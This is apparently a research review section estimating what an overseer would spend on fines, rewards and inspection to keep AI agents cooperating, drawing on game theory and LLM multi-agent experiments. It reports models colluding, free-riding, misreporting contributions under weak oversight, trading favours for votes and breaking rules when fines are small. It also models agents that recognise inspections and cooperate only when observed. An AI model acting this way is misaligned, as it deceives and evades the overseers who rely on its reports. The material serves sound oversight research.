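Bova and colleagues come closest to considering a public budget, but they leave a full comparison of costs and benefits to later work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic model of AI providers and the firms that buy from them, concludes that audits and fines need no additional funds but reduce profits and may slow adoption. In practice, somebody has to pay for the audits. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but the regulator has to pay for them.

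The basic race model gives a rough estimate of how large a central incentive would have to be. At a risk of 60%, an unsafe developer earns about 10 more per round than a safe one if their rivals are safe, and about 30 more if their rivals are unsafe. An expected fine just above 10 per round would therefore keep developers in a safe industry from becoming unsafe, but making an unsafe industry safe would take a fine of about 30.

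These amounts are much larger than the safety cost of 1 because most of the temptation comes from the prize. A subsidy that covered the whole cost of safety work would still leave an unsafe developer 9 ahead of a safe one in a safe industry. Doubling the prize would roughly double the necessary fines, even if the cost of safety work didn't rise.

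## How AI agents respond to central rewards and fines

A fine can change what an AI agent does without changing the agent, just as a speed camera makes a driver slow down. If developers train the agent on its payoffs, the fine also changes its later behavior. If users replace agents that earn little with copies of agents that earn more, fines change which agents are in use.

The evolutionary models describe populations that change through such copying. Most experiments with language models instead test how a model responds, without retraining, to the incentives and earlier rounds of the game in its prompt.

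### Penalties and written rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether penalties stop language models from colluding. Two simulated firms repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce. If each firm specialises in one good, competition falls and customers pay more, so the penalties were meant to stop the firms from cooperating. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, in six combinations.

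A public file listed the rules and penalties, and a program applied them. It checked how concentrated each market was, how far each firm specialised and whether the firms changed their output together. An offending firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. The program could also suspend a firm for several rounds. Firms that let competition recover earned credits towards lower fines. Each round, the firms' prompts included a notice of their status and how to improve it.

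Each condition had 90 runs:

| | No rules | Written ban only | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations. The written ban had no reliable effect, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it.

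The threat of penalties was seldom enough by itself. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The study does not estimate what this enforcement would cost. It also measures collusion by market concentration and specialisation, which the program penalised directly, so the firms may have learned to stay below the program's thresholds while colluding in other ways.

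### Contributions that ignore the stakes

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 collective-risk games with five models. The games followed the rules of Milinski's experiment, in which six players try to collect 120 units, but the risk of losing everything if the group fell short ranged from zero to certainty. The games had no fines or rewards. A group does best by giving nothing when the risk is below 50% and by giving exactly 120 units, such as 20 per player, when it is above.

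The table shows results for groups of six copies of the same model. In the middle column, the prompt used neutral wording and told players that only their own payoff mattered.

| Model | Given at zero risk | Given at zero risk, own payoff stressed | Groups reaching the target, all risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% |
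| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

All the models except Grok gave almost the same amount at every risk above zero. Three of them usually identified the more profitable strategy when asked in separate calls, but their contributions did not follow their answers. An institution that rewarded these models for contributing would mostly pay for contributions they would have made anyway.

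Instructions can change how an agent responds. When the prompt stressed the agent's own payoff, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 7.7 units at a risk of 10% and 20.1 units at 90%. An incentive could therefore affect an agent told to maximise profit but not a copy with vaguer instructions.

Qwen's groups failed because its players usually gave their share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini players always succeeded, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Huynh and colleagues calculate that 92% of the failed mixed games that included Qwen would have succeeded if its last-round zeros had been normal contributions. A fine in the last round might therefore be enough to prevent most of these failures, if Qwen responded to it.

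### A manager with a budget

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), one player in a group of five is the manager, who can fine and reward the others. Each player has 20 tokens per round, and contributions are multiplied by 1.6. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens on fines and 10 on rewards. Each token spent lowers or raises another player's earnings by 3 tokens, but it also reduces the manager's own earnings.

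A player who gives nothing earns 13.6 tokens more than one who gives all 20. The manager must spend five tokens to deter one such free rider, so the budget for fines is enough to deter two but not all four workers.

In the study, Grok 3 cooperated 16% of the time without a manager and 100% of the time with one, counting any contribution above zero as cooperation. But the players with a manager could also talk to one another, and talk alone raised Grok's cooperation to 95%. Talk alone raised Qwen Plus's cooperation from zero to 62%, and talk with a manager produced rates of 56% to 76%. Small differences are weak evidence of an effect here, because DeepSeek V3 cooperated 64% of the time in one set of runs without talk or a manager and 97% in another.

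Mixed groups drawn from five model families give better evidence, because their agents could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, these groups cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, the five mixes that included Qwen cooperated between 80.5% and 90% of the time, while the mix without Qwen reached 99.5%. Each mix had only two runs without a manager.

Managers may not have to spend much on fines or rewards to sustain cooperation. When Seyedin and colleagues put a manager from one model family in charge of four workers from another, the workers cooperated at least 91% of the time, and the results list no fines or rewards.

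Paying elected managers 5 tokens per round encouraged private deals, such as favours in exchange for votes. Qwen's offers rose from 12 to 26 per 100 decisions, and three other models made offers only when managers received the salary. GPT-4o made none with or without it.

Reduced oversight made some models less honest. When punishments were anonymous, the share of messages that misstated a player's contribution rose from zero to 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok. Qwen's share stayed at about 21%. Elections did little to discipline managers. Groups of identical models never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48.

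### Reasoning models and peer sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Gürerk's experiment for groups of seven language-model agents. In each of 15 rounds, agents chose a community with or without peer sanctions and then contributed up to 20 tokens.

The last five models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Results are averages over five runs, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, which had one run each.

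| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

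The reasoning models contributed less, and o1-mini often explained that free riding would maximise its own payoff. At its medium setting, o3-mini always joined the sanctioning community but gave only about half of its tokens. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current reasoning models may not show the same gap.

Unlike people in the original experiment, every model rewarded others more often than it punished them. Changing the strength of punishment had little effect. When each token spent on punishment took away one unit instead of three, Llama gave 18.8 tokens and o1-mini gave 6.1. Both amounts were slightly higher than with the stronger punishment, although each figure comes from a single run.

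Other studies also suggest that peer punishment suits language models poorly. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), it lowered their final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas it had raised people's by about 12. Agents that wrote their own rules in *Internal vs. External* (2026) proposed administrative penalties but avoided costly peer punishment, whereas an external optimiser adopted it. However, nobody enforced the administrative penalties, so the agents only read them and decided whether to comply.

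### When a small fine backfires

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) varied the size of the fine. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant under a regulation that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

The prompt mentioned no fine, a fine of $2,400 with an unlikely audit, $4,800 with a possible audit or $7,200 with a likely audit. Each combination had 25 trials. These are some of the compliance rates:

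| Model | Rule as an order, no fine | Rule as an order, small fine | Rule as information, no fine | Rule as information, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |

In the imitation models, a fine that is too small slows the spread of defection or does nothing. With AI agents, a small fine was often worse than none, because it made breaking the rule and paying the fine seem worthwhile. With the large fine, Gemini's compliance with the order returned to 100%. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash followed the order at every fine level, so fines were unnecessary for them.

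The experiment raised the fine and the chance of an audit together, so it cannot show which mattered more. The agents also never paid anything, since the fines existed only in the prompt.

Publicising a fine can be a cheap alternative to raising it. When the fine was small and the rule was stated as information, telling Grok that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. But under the same conditions, an urgent deadline brought compliance down to 9% or lower in all twelve models. An institution that tested its fines only on routine purchases would miss the effect of deadlines.

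How an institution explains its incentives also affects how AI agents respond to them. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models almost always chose the most profitable report when the prompt listed the expected payoff of each option. They chose truthful reporting much less often when they had to work out from the audit rule that it paid best. Stating expected payoffs should therefore make a strong penalty more effective, but it would also show models when a penalty is too weak to make truthful reporting the most profitable option.

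### Comparing a regulator with other schemes

Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents traded goods in a simulated market for 200 rounds in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026). An agent could accept a trade and keep the other side's goods without delivering its own. Programmed defectors joined every 50 rounds until there were 16 of them.

A central regulator warned offenders, then fined them 2, 4 or 6 units and finally suspended them for three rounds. Total earnings per honest agent were:

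| Scheme | First 50 rounds | Last 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal scheme | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Central regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Costly peer sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |

The regulator made no difference until the defectors arrived. Over the whole run, it was worth about 0.4 units per honest agent per round, so it would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that. This comparison includes what agents spent on peer sanctions but not the cost of running the regulator or mediator.

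The mediator did best because neither side could cheat once both had let it carry out their trade. If an overseer can prevent defection directly, it may not need to pay for incentives. But each scheme ran only once, so a repeat could change the ranking.

### Agents that learn from payments

Earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their behaviour to earn more reward, showed how a central agent can learn which payments to make. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) added a planning agent to two-player games. The planning agent could give each player up to 3 units or take up to 3 away, and it aimed to maximise the players' total payoff from the game.

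The total payoff does not include the payments, so they can raise it only by changing what the players learn. The planner therefore predicts each player's next learning step and adjusts its payments so that this step raises the total payoff as much as possible, after allowing for a small cost of paying.

For example, suppose that a player cooperates with probability p and defecting earns it g more. If the planner pays θ for cooperating, one learning step changes p by about

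η × p²(1 − p)² × (θ − g)

where η is the learning rate. As in the replicator equation, cooperation grows only if θ exceeds g. But p(1 − p) is squared, so learning is much slower when cooperation is rare. At 1% cooperation, a population of imitators changes about 4% as fast as at 50%, while a learner of this kind changes only 0.16% as fast.

In the prisoner's dilemma of Baumann and colleagues, g is 1 and each cooperator adds 2 to the total payoff. Raising θ by one unit therefore adds 2ηp²(1 − p)² to the expected total payoff after the player's next step. The planner uses this slope to adjust its payments, although it sets a separate payment for each of the four possible outcomes.

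Players started with a 25% chance of cooperating. The table shows the chance that both cooperate after 4,000 rounds, averaged over ten runs:

| Game | No payments | With payments | 4,000 rounds after payments stop | Average payment per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 0.77 |
| Hawk–dove game | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 0.41 |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 0.45 |

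Cooperation lasted only in the stag hunt, which matches Zino and colleagues' result on when incentives can safely fade.

The planner also learned the "first carrot, then stick" strategy on its own, and its payments fell towards zero after it switched from rewards to punishment. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the same switch.

These low costs depend on good information. When the planner had to estimate payoffs from observed play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61%, and the average payment rose from 0.77 to 3.31.

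More recent work trains language models by reinforcement learning, but without a central institution. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), models in simulated markets learned to take the actions that their training rivals rewarded, but only if they readily tried those actions. A central reward would probably have the same limit, because an agent can't learn from a reward for cooperating if it never tries cooperating.

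### Changing which agents are in use

Huynh and colleagues also calculated which of their five models would spread if agents copied higher earners under the Fermi rule, with β = 1 and rare mutation. They used payoffs from their mixed games and did not simulate the copying with live models.

In a population of six, which forms a single group, Qwen spread most because it gave less than the other players. At a risk of 90%, only 47% of groups reached the target under this selection, compared with 76% if each model was equally likely. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, Gemini spread most at risks of 50% and 90%. Gemini already overtook Qwen at seven or eight agents, although a different model could spread most under weak selection or with another set of models.

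A fine could change this outcome even if no model changed how much it gave. In a group that reaches the target, a player that gives 18 units earns 2 more than one that gives 20. With a fine of more than 2 for giving less than 20, the first player would earn less than the second, so users who copied the higher earner in that group would no longer choose the free rider. Huynh and colleagues did not test such a fine.

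## What an overseer of AI agents would have to spend

The formulas for finite populations can give a rough budget for overseeing AI agents that trade, negotiate or write code. Here, the companies and people who run the agents (their operators) copy one another. An operator that sees a rival's agents earning more may adopt the rival's model, instructions or settings, and with them the tendency to cooperate or defect.

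### What the symbols stand for

| Quantity | Among deployed agents | How an overseer could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Agents whose dispositions change independently | Count the operators and model versions behind the agents, then test how often they change together |
| g | Extra profit from an uncooperative disposition | Give matched agents with different dispositions the same work |
| β | How strongly operators copy the more profitable disposition | Compare operators' switches with the profit differences they saw |
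| Mutation | New versions, edited instructions and drift | Retest agents after every update, whatever they earn |

An overseer can also measure g with payments. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose that the overseer keep adjusting its payments to make a learning agent's total reward as low as possible, while the agent tries to raise it. On average, the payments eventually cancel the differences between the agent's options, which reveals g. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. Raising a payment until the agent switches is unreliable, because a learning agent also responds to earlier payments.

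β is 1 if, when two dispositions differ in profit by one unit, operators move to the better one 2.7 times as often as to the worse one. β is probably the least known of the four quantities, since operators rarely publish their switching decisions or the profits behind them. Offering a language model higher stakes does not measure β. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), larger payoffs made defection more common in the evolutionary model but less common among five language models taken together.

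Without a control group, an overseer could mistake the effect of rewriting agents' instructions for the effect of its fines. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place, with instructions that Claude had rewritten from those of a profitable agent. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers. It also rose from 38% to 67% in a control where the experimenters replaced and copied agents at random. The second rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting alone may favour some behaviours.

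Developers often release new versions of their agents. In 2024 and 2025, they released or substantially updated 24 of the 30 agents listed on the AI Agent Index website.

### Selection among language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, applied replicator dynamics to six language models. The models played four social dilemmas in every combination, with instructions to maximise their own points. The researchers then calculated which models would spread if users moved to those that performed better. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the population achieved:

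| Rules | Equal shares of all six models | After 1,000 steps of selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that can play for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

Selection made cooperation even rarer in the one-off game and nearly universal under the other rules. The contracts only move money between players, so an overseer that enforces them does not have to fund the payments. However, the calculation leaves out mutation and the cost of enforcement.

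The outcome can also depend on the population's initial mix of types. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents wrote programs that could read each other's code before playing. One type of agent had to avoid deception, another could use it, and a third maximised its payoff. The third type took over in a game about collecting coins. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of the honest type was stable, and so was a population of the deceptive type. A temporary incentive could therefore have a lasting effect in the prisoner's dilemma, but probably not in the coin game.

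### An illustrative bill

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 independent agents play the donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and β = 1, and the overseer's target is 99%. The gap g is 1.002, and Duong and Han's formula adds a margin of only 0.005, so an incentive of about 1.01 per agent per round is enough.

With 990 cooperators, rewards cost about 1,000 per round. Fines cost about 10, assuming the overseer spends one unit for every unit it takes away. If inspecting an agent costs 0.1, inspection adds 100 to the cost of either scheme. Fines then cost about 110 in total, and inspection accounts for more than 90% of that.

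| Case | Incentive | Rewards | Fines | Rewards and inspection | Fines and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% cooperators | 1.01 | 997 | 10 | 1,097 | 110 |
| 80% cooperators | 1.01 | 805 | 201 | 905 | 301 |
| 99% cooperators, 10% errors of each kind | 1.26 | 1,122 | 136 | 1,222 | 236 |
| 99% cooperators, g ten times larger | 10.02 | 9,924 | 100 | 10,024 | 200 |
| 80% cooperators, 10% errors, g ten times larger | 12.53 | 9,273 | 3,258 | 9,373 | 3,358 |

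In the first case, cooperation creates 990 units per round, and the fine scheme costs about a ninth of that. Errors more than double this cost because most of the fines fall on cooperators. If g increases tenfold, rewards cost about ten times as much, but the total cost of the fine scheme less than doubles because inspection costs the same as before.

Establishing cooperation costs extra. If each operator compares its agent with one other per round, an incentive of 2 raises cooperation from 1% to 99% in about 20 rounds. Including inspection, this costs about 21,900 with fines alone, or 7,900 if the overseer switches from rewards to fines when cooperation reaches 50%. The lower figure equals the cost of 72 rounds of maintenance.

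Spot checks could reduce the overseer's largest expense, which is inspection. If the overseer inspects a tenth of the agents each round and fines defectors 10.07, inspection costs 10 and fines still cost about 10 on average. But this works only if operators compare profits over many rounds. If they copy whoever did better in the last round, nine out of ten defectors look more successful than cooperators. A huge fine on the tenth can't make up for this, because the probability that it copies a cooperator can't rise above 1. With β = 1, the overseer would have to inspect at least 32% of agents per round, however large the fine.

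### When versions change often

The cost calculation assumes a steady 99% share of cooperators, but the incentive formula assumes mutation so rare that the population is nearly always uniform.

More frequent mutation makes the margin of 0.005 far too small. One random switch somewhere in the population every two rounds is enough to lower average cooperation to about 79%. To keep it at 99%, the overseer needs a larger incentive:

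| Agents that switch at random per round | Incentive needed | Rewards and inspection | Fines and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.20 | 1,289 | 112 |
| 0.5% | 2.09 | 2,166 | 121 |
| 1% | 6.29 | 6,322 | 163 |
| More than 1.01% | None is large enough | – | – |

Above 1.01%, new defectors appear faster than operators can copy cooperators, even if every comparison favours cooperation. The overseer would then have to slow updates, test new versions before release or accept a lower target.

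Updates may also not be random. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that newer models' bias towards cooperation survived selection in a population of 12, but cites a study of hundreds of agents in which newer models made outcomes worse. If most updates favour defection, the overseer needs a larger incentive than the table shows.

### Agents that change in blocks

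Agents that run the same model with the same instructions are likely to change together. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found that nearly all the agents it covers rely on the GPT, Claude and Gemini model families.

If the 1,000 agents switched in three equal blocks, g would stay the same, but the margin would grow from 0.005 to 2.3 and the sufficient incentive to 3.3. With β = 0.1, the sufficient incentive would be 24, compared with 1.05 for independent agents. An overseer that doesn't know β can therefore estimate the sufficient incentive for 1,000 independent agents, but not for three blocks. Whenever a block switched to defection, a third of the agents would also defect at once, which could do far more harm than a few scattered defections.

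Blocks have some advantages for the overseer, which may be able to inspect one copy and learn about the rest. An operator that considers its total profit also has less reason to defect, because its own agents lose each other's help. If everyone is cooperating, an operator with 333 of the 1,000 agents gains only about 0.34 per agent by switching them all to defection, and an operator with more than half of the agents would lose by doing so.

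*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly extra copies of a model stop adding independent information. N forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. The correlation among copies of one small Llama model was 0.70, so even 1,000 copies would count as 1.4 forecasters. Across model families, the correlation was 0.40, and ten agents counted as 2.2. These numbers are based on errors in answering questions, so an overseer cannot simply substitute them for N when calculating what it would have to spend. It would have to measure the correlation between changes in the agents' cooperation.

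Models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), so counting providers is not enough to establish that agents are independent. A population can also lose its independence over time. In eight of ten runs of one of Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

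### When fines do not reach the right behaviour

A developer that retrains a model can change every copy without any operator copying a rival. The learning rate and the training reward then matter more than β, and a fine has no effect on training unless the reward includes it. Incentives can also change behaviour they don't target. When Pilgrim and colleagues ran a market that charged agents for output but not for mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. Fining one measurable kind of defection could have similar side effects.

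**Recognising inspections.** Suppose the overseer inspects 10% of rounds, and an agent recognises a share d of these inspections and cooperates during them. The fine then has to exceed

g × (1 − 0.1d) / (0.1 × (1 − d))

If the agent never recognises an inspection, the fine needed to deter defection is about 10. If it recognises 90% of inspections, the fine needed is 91, and the overseer's records show cooperation in nine out of ten inspections. If it recognises all of them, no fine works. Inspecting every round avoids this problem, but the overseer then has to pay the full cost of inspection.

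**Rare opportunities.** The gain from defecting, g, can average 1 even when a few temptations are very large. Defection might bring 0.5 in most rounds but 500 in one round per thousand. A fine of 1.01 deters the ordinary defections but not the large one. An agent that defects only in that round earns about 0.5 more per round than a cooperator, so its disposition spreads, although it cooperates 99.9% of the time. A higher fine deters more only if the operator can pay it. If the operator has 1,000 units and the overseer catches 5% of defections, the expected fine cannot exceed 50. For larger temptations, the overseer has to restrict what agents can do.

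An operator can pay its agent's fine without weakening selection, as long as it deducts the fine from that agent's profit when comparing agents. The incentive disappears if another company pays, or if the operator treats fines as a general business expense. If an insurer covers 80% of each fine, the fine has to be five times as large to have the same effect. The AI Agent Index describes responsibility as fragmented, since most agents combine one company's model with another company's product. The overseer therefore has to fine whoever can change the agent's disposition.

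### Payments to agents that learn

A separate theory suggests that payments to no-regret learning agents can shrink almost to nothing. An agent's regret is the difference between what it would have earned by always taking the single best action and what it earned. A no-regret agent learns well enough that its average regret per round approaches zero.

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) consider a mediator that wants learning agents to reach a particular equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent gains by switching alone. Payoffs range from 0 to 1, and the mediator offers each agent a small bonus for taking the target action, plus 1 if anyone else deviates. This makes the target action best whatever the others do. As the agents learn this, deviations become rare and the mediator seldom pays the extra 1. It can set a smaller bonus when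 it plans for more rounds.

If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, the guaranteed limit on the average payment falls in proportion to T^(−1/4). With 16 times as many rounds, the limit on the average halves, but the limit on the total rises eightfold. No fixed total budget is enough for every number of rounds.

The mediator has to know the game and an upper limit on the agents' regret. The method in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) removes the need to know the agents' payoffs in advance. The mediator sees only the outcome of each round, and the upper limit on average payments falls roughly as T^(−1/8) over T rounds, so halving it takes about 256 times as many rounds.

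The target also has to be an equilibrium, and mutual cooperation in a one-off donation game is not one. If defecting would earn an agent g more each round, an agent that always cooperates has an average regret of g, however long it plays. To keep it cooperating by means of rewards, the mediator has to pay about g per round indefinitely, as in the bill of 1,000. Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) also prove in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* that some targets require payments that do not shrink. Such payments can still be worthwhile if the overseer values cooperation at more than g.

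Steering theory allows only payments, but a fine slightly above g would also make cooperation the best action. The overseer would then eventually pay mainly for inspection. The overseer could instead change the game, for example through repeated play or contracts, so that cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Temporary payments might then be enough to start cooperation.

Continued mutation keeps the payments from shrinking. If 1% of 1,000 players deviate at random in every round, almost every round has at least one deviator, and the overseer owes nearly everyone the payment of 1. In a two-player game, the overseer would owe that payment in only 1% of rounds. If developers replace agents every 10,000 rounds and the new versions have to learn from scratch, average regret never falls below the level it usually reaches after 10,000 rounds, and the limit on payments stops falling too.
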